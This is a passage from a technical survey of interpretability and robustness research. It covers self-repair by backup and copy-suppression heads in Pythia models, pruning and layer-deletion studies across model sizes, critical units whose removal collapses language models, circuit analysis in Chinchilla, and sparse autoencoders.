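Other attention heads suppress copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "All's fair in love and". Early layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. A copy-suppression head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves "war" as the better guess. This behaviour accounts for about 77% of what one head in GPT-2 small does on ordinary text.

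In the indirect-object task, the same head lowers the score of "Mary", even though "Mary" is correct. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", there is less for the head to suppress, and the score recovers a little. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to two copy-suppression heads. Backup heads respond in the opposite way:

| Type of head | In the intact model | After the name movers are gone |
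|---|---|---|
| Backup | attends less to "Mary" | attends more to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Copy-suppression | attends to "Mary" and lowers its score | attends less to "Mary" and lowers its score less |

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads matter. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

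Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such heads are counterweights already active in the intact model, so nothing switches on. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small fit this description. The results of Gong and colleagues are compatible with this view, since their backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and gradually contributed more as more name movers were removed from the circuit.

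### Accounting for the damage

Gupta and colleagues call the copying heads retrieval heads. The term comes from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), which describes heads that find a short fact in a long text. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains that in the original test, a head is retrieving when the token it attends to most is the token the model outputs.

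For the indirect-object task, a head earns half a point on a prompt if it attends most to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and the model predicts "Mary". It earns another half-point if it attends most from the second "John" to the first. Heads that average at least 0.1 count as retrieval heads, a low threshold that a head can meet by earning half a point on one prompt in five.

The experimenters set the outputs of the strongest retrieval heads to zero and accounted for the result with this equation:

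```
harm = deficit − released suppression − backup response − normalization
```

The terms are all in logits:

- The deficit is what the removed heads had directly contributed to the logit difference.
- Released suppression is how much less the copy-suppression heads now subtract.
- The backup response is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers.
- Normalization is the remaining change, which comes from the final rescaling.
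- Harm is the actual fall in the logit difference.

In one experiment, the results for the smallest and largest models were

410M: 0.797 − 0.583 − 0.161 − 0.120 = −0.067

12B: 0.851 − 0.076 − 0.144 − 0.049 ≈ 0.58

The negative harm at 410M means that the model favoured the correct name slightly more after the heads were removed. The equation is true by definition because the normalization term is whatever the other terms leave over. It shows where the repair came from, but not why it happened.

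### Equal damage in six models

Gupta and colleagues removed heads one after another and estimated the harm at the point where each model had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Removing the same number of heads from each model would have been a poor comparison, because the ten strongest heads contributed from 1.3 to 3.7 logits, depending on the model.

At 410M, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, more than the whole loss. At 12B, it restored only about 0.12, leaving a net loss of 0.38. That is still a mild effect on this task. The 12B model's average logit difference of 4.32 gives odds of about 75 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the net loss lowers them to about 51 to 1.

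A second experiment used 2,000 new prompts and a larger deficit of about 0.8 logits. The experimenters chose the heads using a separate set of prompts, so they could not tailor the choice to the test.

| Model | Deficit | Released suppression | Other heads | Feed-forward layers | Normalization | Harm | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
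| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The decline looks abrupt. The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, while the three larger ones repaired less than half. The drop occurs between 1.4B and 2.8B parameters, where the numbers of layers and heads per layer both increase.

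Repair changed much less within the two pairs of models that differ mainly in the width of the residual stream. It went from 108% at 410M to 104% at 1.4B, and from 46% at 2.8B to 32% at 6.9B. This suggests that the number of heads or layers matters more here than the width of the stream, but the evidence is weak because there was only one training run per size.

### Less suppression to release

In the intact 410M model, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the right answer, or 25% of the logit difference. At 12B, they subtract only 0.2 logits, or 5%. Gupta and colleagues call this standing suppression, and it roughly limits how much the heads can compensate for a loss by suppressing less. For a loss of 0.5 logits, reduced suppression could cover all of it in the 410M model but less than half in the 12B model. It actually covered about 73% at 410M and just over 10% at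 12B.

To explain the difference, the experimenters applied each model's final scoring step after every layer, which shows how the prediction develops. In the four smaller models, the average logit difference rose above its final value and then fell back, which they call overshoot. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was highest at the output. The experimenters suggest that small models overshoot and rely on suppression to correct the excess, whereas large models form the answer more precisely and have less to correct.

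The evidence for this is only suggestive. In saved training snapshots of four Pythia models, standing suppression broadly rose and fell with the overshoot, but the experimenters did not intervene during training to test whether one causes the other. The overshoot also depends on the score used. When they compared "Mary" with the average of all other tokens instead of with "John", the average score peaked at the last layer in all six models. So the smaller models seem to overshoot in scoring "Mary" above "John", but not necessarily in their overall confidence in "Mary".

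Standing suppression also can't explain the repair in the 1B and 1.4B models, where release was close to zero and nearly all of the repair came from other heads.

### Preventing the repair

To test whether the backup heads' response preserved the answer, Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding those heads at their normal outputs. For each model, they chose the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90% of the positive response on the earlier prompts. They then held the copy-suppression heads at their normal outputs as well.

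| Model | Backup heads held | Harm with normal repair | Harm with backup heads held | Harm with both kinds held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 1 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Holding the backup heads increased the harm in every model, so the larger models do have backups that work. The increase was 0.84 logits at 2.8B and 0.30 at 12B, compared with 0.15 at 410M. With both kinds of head held, the harm in the three largest models exceeded the original deficit. (At 1.4B, this procedure also reduced the deficit slightly, to 0.707, so its last two figures are a little low.)

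In the 1B model, a single head accounted for most of the backup response, but freezing it had little effect unless the copy-suppression heads were frozen too. A likely explanation is that the two kinds of repair can replace each other. When the backup head restores "Mary", the copy-suppression heads suppress it as much as before, so they release nothing. When the backup head is frozen, they suppress "Mary" less, and the answer recovers anyway. A release of zero in the accounts therefore doesn't mean that a model has no suppression to release.

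In a further experiment, researchers hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads but left it visible to the rest of the model. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as they had after full removal, but the backup heads hardly responded. The two kinds of head therefore seem to respond to different things, with backup heads reacting to wider changes in the computation and not just to the missing output.

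### More retrieval heads but less net repair

It seems odd that the 12B model should repair less, since it has 389 retrieval heads and the 410M model has only 98. It also spreads its backup response over 34 heads instead of nine. But the number of retrieval heads mostly follows the total number of heads:

| Model | All heads | Retrieval heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 384 | 98 | 26% |
| 1B | 128 | 27 | 21% |
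| 1.4B | 384 | 105 | 27% |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 283 | 28% |
| 6.9B | 1,024 | 266 | 26% |
| 12B | 1,440 | 389 | 27% |

The larger models don't use a bigger share of their heads for retrieval. Having many retrieval heads also doesn't mean that the remaining heads will compensate when some are removed. Suppose one model has four heads that each contribute 1 logit and another has 40 that each contribute 0.1. Removing one head affects the second model much less. But if each model loses heads that contribute 1 logit in total, both end up 1 logit worse off unless the remaining heads contribute more than before. Comparing models after removing the same total contribution therefore shows how much the remaining heads compensate, regardless of how many heads share the work.

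Gupta and colleagues suggest that the heads' responses to the damage may partly cancel in larger models. In the 12B model, the net response of the other heads was only 0.07 logits, but preventing the selected heads from responding increased the harm by 0.30 logits. For example, if some heads contributed 0.30 more after the damage and others 0.23 less, the net response would be 0.07. The two measurements are not directly comparable, because the second also includes effects on later layers. Gupta and colleagues leave the idea for future work.

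Some of the negative changes could be further damage. Rushing and Nanda call it downstream breakage when later components do worse because they relied on the missing head. The backup response combines this breakage with repair. Breakage could matter here because half of a head's retrieval score is for linking the two occurrences of "John". In GPT-2 small, heads of that kind help steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Removing one could therefore do harm that doesn't appear in the deficit and is instead counted as weaker backup. A larger model could then have as much repair as a small one but show weaker backup because it has more breakage.

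The split between suppression and backup also depends on how the experimenters chose the copy-suppression heads. They chose two per model, or one in 192 heads at 410M and one in 720 at 12B. If the largest model spreads suppression over more heads, the experiment would underestimate its standing suppression and count some of the release of that suppression as backup, though the total repair would be the same.

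### Quantized heads and other models

Zeroing a head is more drastic than compressing a model. A common compression method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take at most 16 values. Gupta and colleagues rounded only the weights of retrieval heads in this way. The heads kept working but contributed less.

In Pythia, harm rose unevenly from 0.55 of the deficit at 410M to 0.91 at 12B. The trend matches the ablation results, but the difference between small and large models is smaller, mainly because the 410M model repaired only 45% of the quantization damage. The heads were also fairly resistant to rounding. The 1.4B and 2.8B models never reached the intended deficit of 0.5 logits, so their results come from milder damage.

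The OPT family showed a similar trend under quantization, with harm rising from 0.41 of the deficit at 125M to 0.98 at 6.7B. Under ablation, at a deficit of 0.5 logits, released suppression covered less of the loss as the OPT models grew, and at 6.7B the copy-suppression heads suppressed slightly more than before. But when the experimenters removed increasing numbers of heads, the largest OPT model still repaired a substantial part of the damage. The OPT results therefore support a decline in released suppression more clearly than a general decline in repair after ablation.

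The trend also depends on which heads are removed. In one test, the experimenters removed half of all the heads in each Pythia model, sparing the copy-suppression heads. When the removed heads included most of the ten strongest retrieval heads, repair fell as model size increased but stayed positive. With ordinary random selections, repair stayed near zero and showed no steady trend, perhaps because these selections also removed many of the backup heads.

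All these experiments use one task, built from 30 sentence templates, and the error ranges cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. Results from another model suggest that size alone doesn't determine how much of the loss a network recovers. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, and it recovered about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, while Pythia 6.9B recovered 32% on the indirect-object task. The two studies removed different parts and used different scores, so the gap could come from the method, the task or the training.

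## Pruning and deleting parts of models of different sizes

Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after equal damage. Engineers who prune models to make them cheaper to run usually measure instead how much worse a model gets when they remove a fixed share of it, called the sparsity. Larger models often lose less performance at the same sparsity, but the evidence is much better for single weights and for image models than for whole units in language models.

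### Removing single weights

In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, with 3 to 24 layers and 256 to 1,536 stream dimensions. They trained each version for a million seconds, or about 12 days, and then briefly on a specific task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Next, they set the 15% of weights closest to zero to exactly zero, retrained the model until it had nearly recovered its accuracy, and repeated both steps until up to 90% of the weights were zero.

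Larger models could lose more of their weights before accuracy fell much. For most limits on the number of remaining weights, a large model pruned heavily was more accurate than a small one pruned lightly. The larger models had taken fewer training steps in the same time, so less complete training might have made them easier to compress. Li and colleagues checked this by rounding the weights of snapshots from different stages of training to 4 bits. Model size had a large effect on the results and training stage had little, but the check did not cover pruning.

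They also concluded that deep networks withstand pruning better than wide ones, because a model with 24 layers and 768 dimensions outperformed one with 12 layers and 1,536 dimensions at most final sizes. But they compared the models with the same number of weights left, not with the same share removed. A standard transformer layer with d dimensions has about 12d² weights, so the deep model has about 170 million weights in its layers and the wide one about 340 million. Pruning each to 100 million removes 41% of the deep model's layer weights and 71% of the wide one's. The wide model could therefore be just as tolerant at equal sparsity and still perform worse in this comparison.

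Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, pruned far larger models, including OPT-175B and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, without any retraining. Their method takes one layer at a time and tries to preserve its output. After deleting a weight, it adjusts other weights to compensate. The damage that remains after the best possible adjustment is, in effect,

damage = weight² × (the part of its input that the layer's other inputs can't reproduce)

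Deleting a large weight can therefore do little damage if its input is redundant. In the earlier example, the next layer weighted neuron A by 10 and its copy B by −9. A method of this kind could delete B's weight and lower A's from 10 to 1, which keeps the total at 3. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights and leaves the others unchanged, would also delete B's weight, but the total would rise to 30.

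On OPT-175B, magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and failed completely beyond 30%. SparseGPT deleted 60% of the weights, more than 100 billion, with a negligible rise in perplexity. At 50% sparsity, perplexity barely rose in the largest OPT and BLOOM models but rose more in smaller ones. The gap also appeared under a stricter rule that deletes two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern some chips can use to run faster.

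*SparseLLM* (2024) reports that when OPT models are pruned to the same sparsity, at 70% or above, the larger ones have lower perplexity. This is weaker evidence that larger models tolerate pruning better, because they start with lower perplexity. On one set of Wikipedia articles, the unpruned 2.7B model scored 12.47 and the 13B model 10.13, so the 13B model's perplexity could rise by a larger proportion and still be lower.

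A neuron can lose half of its weights and still function, so none of this shows that large models have many spare units. Frantar and Alistarh note that researchers can readily delete 90% of the individual weights in ResNet50, an image classifier, but that removing more than half of its weights in whole columns without losing accuracy is difficult even with extensive retraining.

### Removing whole neurons and heads

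Simoncini, Varghese and colleagues (2026), in *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, posted in October 2026, removed whole feed-forward neurons and attention heads from 27 models and left the remaining weights unchanged. Their measure of sparsity is the share of computation removed, not the share of units. The method ranks every unit in a model on a single scale:

1. Each unit gets an initial score based on how strongly small changes to its weights affect the model's loss.
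2. For a chosen sparsity, the method finds the score at which a cut would remove the right amount of computation. Instead of cutting there, it multiplies each unit's activity by 1/(1 + e^(−(score − threshold)/τ)), where τ sets how gradual the cut is.
3. It does this for 14 sparsity levels, from 5% to 70%, and averages the resulting losses. It then adjusts the scores, but not the model's weights, to reduce that average.
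4. After 300 rounds of adjustment, it ranks the units by score. To reach any sparsity, it removes units from the bottom of the ranking.

The gradual cut matters because keeping or removing a unit entirely doesn't show which way its score should move. With τ = 0.2, the setting for image models, a unit at the threshold keeps half of its activity, one scoring 0.2 above it keeps 73%, and one scoring 1 above it keeps 99%. Changing a unit's score has much effect only near a threshold, so using 14 thresholds covers more of the ranking.

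The 18 vision models had 22 million to 7 billion parameters. In the main test, the model turned each ImageNet photograph into a vector, and the 20 training photographs with the most similar vectors voted on its class. These are the falls in accuracy at 50% sparsity:

| Family | Smaller model | Fall | Larger model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | ViT-S | 33.2 points | ViT-H | 5.3 points |
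| DINOv3 | ViT-B | 26.1 points | ViT-H+ | 1.8 points |

Two other families, AugReg and SigLIPv2, showed the same trend. The larger DINOv3 model, ViT-H+, stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its original accuracy up to 40% sparsity. At 60% sparsity, it still classified 79.4% of the photographs correctly, 5.6 points lower than before pruning.

Every other pruning method tested on that model scored below 20% at the same sparsity. But on the largest DeiT-III model, an earlier method called SnapViT came within 1.1 points of the new method at 50% sparsity. SnapViT can shift pruning from one layer to another, but it can't change the order in which it removes neurons within a layer. A poor result may therefore reflect a poor choice of units, and a model's measured tolerance for pruning is only a lower bound on how much it could lose.

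Pruning a large model can also be better than using a smaller intact one. In WebSSL, a family of six vision models, pruned versions of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models outperformed the intact 2- and 5-billion-parameter models, respectively, with the same amount of computation. This comparison used only the ImageNet test. The models within each of these families differ in more than width, so the results show an effect of overall scale.

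Size mattered much less for the nine text models, which turn passages into vectors for searching and comparing. The scores below are averages over 41 English-language tasks.

| Model | Intact score | Points lost at 50% sparsity | Points lost at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE small | 64.3 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| BGE base | 65.2 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| BGE large | 65.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| E5 base | 62.5 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| E5 large | 62.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
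| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.1 | 15.7 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.1 | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.6 | 10.8 | 15.7 |

Model family mattered more than size. BGE and E5 read text in both directions, while Qwen3 is built like a text generator, so each token can draw only on earlier ones. Simoncini and colleagues did not test models that generate text, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. The method may also have ranked units less well in Qwen3 8B, the largest text model, because it used 600 passages for that model and up to 1,000 for the others.

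A large model that tolerates pruning well isn't necessarily worth pruning. Pruning hurt the large version of E5 less than the base version, but the two scored nearly the same when intact, so the intact base model always did better than a large model pruned to use the same amount of computation.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Deleting a layer tests depth instead of width. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models generally kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic at every size.

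*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any layer except the first barely raised perplexity. The residual stream helps explain this, because deleting a layer removes only what that layer adds to the stream. The first layer seems to differ because it converts the raw token vectors into a form that the later layers can use.

These experiments don't compare sizes fairly, because one layer is a smaller share of a deeper model. One layer is 8% of GPT-2 small's 12 layers but only 2% of GPT-2 XL's 48. Large models can lose many more than one layer, though. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models*, cite work by Gromov and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B still did well on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after losing 40% of its layers.

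It is tempting to conclude that the middle layers of large models mostly repeat one another. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, tested something close to this in 16 language models with 70 million to 27 billion parameters. They compared the stream's contents after different layers and combined the similarities into a single number:

effective depth = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

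Here L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average similarity between the stream's contents at layers k apart, and the sum runs over every distance k from 1 to L − 1. The effective depth would be 1 if the stream looked the same after every layer, and L if its contents were unrelated from one layer to the next. Models with at least 7 billion parameters had 32 to 64 layers but an effective depth of only 1.15 to 2.30.

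Most of this apparent waste follows from the stream being a running total. Suppose every layer adds something entirely new and equally large. After 21 layers, the stream still contains everything it had after 20, so the similarity between the two states is 20/21, or 0.95. Applying this to all pairs of layers gives a model with L layers an effective depth of 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.94 for 32 layers and can never reach 2.

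In the standard measurement, 15 of the 16 models fell below this reference value, by 20–44%, largely because the layers' contributions resembled one another. Within each family, the gap was roughly the same at every size. For example, it was 40–41% in all three OLMo-2 models, which range from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. Gahtan and colleagues therefore found no sign that layers repeat one another more in larger models. They also warn that a low effective depth doesn't mean layers are unused, and that the measure is not a guide to pruning.

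### A few units that a model can't lose

A model can fail completely when it loses three specific units, even if it tolerates the loss of billions of weights. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found small sets of critical units in all 21 language models they tested, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the vectors of a 30-token text 100 times and ranked the units by how much their activity changed. They then set units to zero one after another, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity on the text had risen at least tenfold.

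The sets contained between 3 and 45 units. The table shows how removing some of them affected perplexity on a larger collection of Wikipedia text.

| Model | Units removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1,760,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 9.8 | 96,400 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1,580,000 |
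| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 10.9 | 1,480,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3,860,000 |

Several of the damaged models did much worse than a model that assigned equal probability to 100,000 tokens, which means their predictions were confidently wrong. After the removal, three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which included tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge.

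The number of units needed did not rise steadily with model size. Three were enough in both the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model, so larger models were not reliably harder to damage in this way. The counts are upper limits, though, because the search follows one ranking and could include units that don't matter. The set of 45 in the 32B model may contain a much smaller set that accounts for most of the damage.

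In the two models where Qin and colleagues tried every combination of the four units, performance collapsed only when they removed all four. Removing any three from Llama 3.2 1B raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Removing the units one at a time would have missed this effect.

Several controls support the finding. In three of the largest models, removing up to 1,000 units at random, or the 1,000 with the highest activations or gradients, did far less damage than removing the few selected units. The collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision, so rounding errors did not cause it. It was also nearly the same in related models with different training, which suggests that the weak point forms early and survives later fine-tuning.

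Most of these units belong to the last step of a feed-forward layer, which turns the neurons' activity into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. They are therefore probably coordinates of that vector, each combining the output of thousands of neurons, rather than neurons in the usual sense. The paper counts more than 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model, which has about 2.4 million ordinary feed-forward neurons, so its figures for the share of neurons removed aren't comparable with those of other studies.

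It is also unclear what the units do. When the experimenters scaled the activity of the seven units in Llama 3.3 70B, the results were odd:

| Activity of the seven units | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| normal | 5.5 |
| half of normal | 6.1 |
| 30% of normal | 2,194 |
| zero | 3,850,000 |
| normal size, opposite sign | 25.8 |

If the units mainly carried information in their sign, reversing the sign should have been at least as harmful as removing their activity. The size of the activity seems to matter more than its sign. One possible reason is that a few very large values affect how the model rescales its vectors. But removing the rescaling step from one layer at a time did not prevent the collapse in Llama 3.2 1B, which is evidence against a simple version of this idea.

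### Why tolerance and fragility can go together

Suppose a model has a million units and fails only if it loses four particular ones. If someone removes 1,000 units at random, the chance of removing all four is about one in a trillion. Removing 10% of the units raises that chance to one in 10,000, and removing half raises it to one in 16. A good pruning method would be safer than random removal because it would rank at least one of the four highly and keep it. Someone trying to make the model fail would need to remove only those four, or 0.0004% of the units.

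In pruning experiments, researchers look for the least harmful way to remove a given share of a model, whereas Qin and colleagues looked for one of the most harmful. Casper and colleagues deleted units from image classifiers at random, so their tests fall between the two. The choice of what to remove can make a huge difference even at a fixed sparsity. Simoncini and colleagues pruned one vision model, AugReg ViT-B, in several orders. The intact model's accuracy was about 84%.

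| Order of removal | 20% sparsity | 40% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized ranking | 80.1% | 69.1% | 45.2% |
| Random | 58.2% | 14.7% | 7.9% |
| Units with the smallest weights first | 7.3% | 4.2% | 2.5% |

Removing the units that looked least important by weight did far more damage than removing units at random, even though it seemed a sensible way to prune the model. A larger model that scores better when pruned by the best ranking therefore won't necessarily withstand other kinds of damage better.

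### What an average score can hide

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so it changes little when a model loses an ability that few tokens depend on. Suppose one token in 1,000 requires a certain skill, and pruning almost completely removes that skill, lowering the probability of the right answer on those tokens from 90% to 1%. The loss on each of them rises by ln(90), or 4.5, but the average loss rises by only 0.0045. A perplexity of 10 would rise to about 10.05.

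Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) give a less extreme example in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. They pruned GPT-2 small in several ways, then tested it on simple stories and on the indirect-object task, where the model has to choose "Mary" over "John".

| Parts removed | Perplexity on stories | Logit difference | Right name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
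| None | 11.5 | 2.94 | 94.8% |
| 30% of neurons, smallest weights first | 74.6 | −2.48 | 17.7% |
| 30% of heads, at random | 140.1 | −0.71 | 36.4% |

The model with missing neurons had the better perplexity of the two, yet it did much worse on the names. All 26 heads of the known circuit were still there, but the main copying heads now attended mostly to "John". Perplexity got clearly worse in both models, but ranking two pruned models by it can put them in the wrong order. Faumi and Sumanathilaka blame the loss of the largest neurons, which is hard to accept because their procedure removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights.

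Perplexity can also improve without improving task accuracy. *OPTIMA* (2025) describes a method for readjusting the remaining weights after pruning. In one model at 50% sparsity, the method cut perplexity from 327 to 216, but average accuracy on a set of tasks stayed at about 50%.

Averages over tasks can also hide large losses. At 60% sparsity, the BGE large text model lost 19.6 points on search tasks but only 5.3 on the other tasks. The largest SigLIPv2 vision model lost 10.5 points on ImageNet at 50% sparsity. The same pruned model's losses on other image collections ranged from 0.8 points for satellite photographs to 39.6 points for types of aircraft. The ability to distinguish similar categories was often the first to decline. If the extra units in larger models mostly serve rare or difficult features, a broad average is a poor test of whether pruning has removed them.

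### What tolerance reveals about redundant units

If a model does as well on a test after losing half of its neurons and heads, the removed units may still have had different roles. Some may have been copies of units that remain, some may have been inactive, and others may have detected things that the test never included. The dead neurons that Voita and colleagues found in larger OPT models could partly explain why SparseGPT does less damage to those models, since deleting a dead neuron's outgoing weights doesn't change the model's output.

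The units that survive pruning aren't necessarily unique either. If two units do the same job and the model needs only one, a good pruning method will remove one and then rank the other as essential. A small effect from removing one unit doesn't establish whether another unit does the same job, as the French neurons in Pythia showed.

Refitting the remaining weights after pruning gives more direct evidence of redundancy. When the larger DINOv3 model was pruned to 60% sparsity with SnapViT, it scored below 20% without refitting but about 61% with it. The remaining units evidently still carried much of the information that seemed lost. In AugReg ViT-B, refitting improved the results of the new method by up to 8.8 points.

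Larger models can tolerate pruning better without being better at self-repair. In the Pythia models, self-repair after the loss of retrieval heads was weaker at larger sizes. Larger models could still do better after losing the least useful half of their units if those units contributed less to begin with. To find out how much of the tolerance comes from redundancy, researchers could prune several sizes of one language-model family with and without refitting the remaining weights, and compare how much performance refitting restores at each size.

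## Following the same circuits from small models to large ones

Pruning and deletion tests measure how much a model depends on its parts, but they don't explain how the parts work together. Tracing a circuit does, and because it takes so much work, researchers have mostly done it in small models. The indirect-object circuit, for example, comes from GPT-2 small. At least four things could carry over from such a study to a much larger model:

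| What may carry over | What that would mean for the indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|
| The method | The same experiments also find a circuit in the larger model |
| The algorithm | The larger model also detects the repeated name, turns attention away from it and copies the other name |
| The kind of component | The larger model also has name-mover heads that do the copying |
| The exact position | Those heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |

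A larger model could use the same kind of head in a different layer, or it could reach the same answer by different steps, which the same experiments would still reveal. A head's number within its layer can't identify the matching head in another model, because the numbering is arbitrary and swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged.

### Circuit analysis in a 70-billion-parameter model

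Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested the method on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model more than 500 times as large as GPT-2 small. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, for which the model has to output the letter of the right answer. Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do this:

| Chinchilla model | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
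|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%. The 7B model apparently had some of the knowledge but couldn't convert an answer into its letter. In an artificial version of the task that required no knowledge, only the 70B model beat guessing.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and a feed-forward block, for a total of 5,200 components. The experimenters calculated how much each component directly raised the correct letter's logit relative to those of the other letters. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. To check this, they ran the model on one question but replaced these 45 components' outputs with those from another question. The model then mostly chose the correct letter for the other question. The method therefore carried over to a larger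 model, although the test covered only six topics that Chinchilla was good at, and mainly the last steps of the circuit.

Explaining what the components did was harder. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attends from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copies it. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token. It attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query, and copies information from their value vectors. In the correct letter heads, three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to select the right letter. The keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, which suggested that they stood for "first item", "second item" and so on.

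If that explanation is right, the same three dimensions should also work with other labels:

| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the options, or no introductory sentence | The three dimensions worked about as well |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | They recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 as labels | The model did the task poorly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

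The heads seem to use a partly general feature for an item's place in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. The explanation's failure on altered inputs may have little to do with size. The smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task, so they have no working circuit for comparison, and researchers seldom test explanations of small circuits on inputs like these.

Even in small models, mistakes in switching off attention heads can be easy to miss. An attention layer mixes its heads' outputs, so a program has to switch a head off before the mixing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a faulty procedure with a corrected one in GPT-2 small. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.06, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

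### Sparse autoencoders on larger models

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for features in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder works in two steps:

```
feature activities = f(activations × encoder weights + bias)
reconstruction     = feature activities × decoder weights + bias
```

A sparse autoencoder has many more features than the activations have dimensions, but it is trained so that only a few are active at once. Each feature has a direction, given by its decoder weights, and researchers can look for what the texts that activate the feature have in common.

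Researchers at Anthropic applied this method to a single-layer language model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, in 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), dates the extraction of features from models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. The method clearly succeeded on the larger model, but this did not show that the features themselves carry over, because the researchers trained a new autoencoder for that model.

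Newer tools also trace connections between features, but they require a lot of compute. Cross-layer transcoders, which imitate a model's feed-forward blocks using sparse features, can take thousands of GPU-hours to train for a 9-billion-parameter model. Barez and colleagues consider this approach impractical for the largest models. Many recent models also have mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. Changing an activation in one layer can change which networks later layers use, which makes it hard to isolate the activation's own effect.

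Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested more directly whether features carry over. For pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models, they trained one linear map (with a constant added) from the smaller model's residual stream to the larger model's, and another in the opposite direction. They used both maps to convert an autoencoder for the smaller model into one for the larger model.

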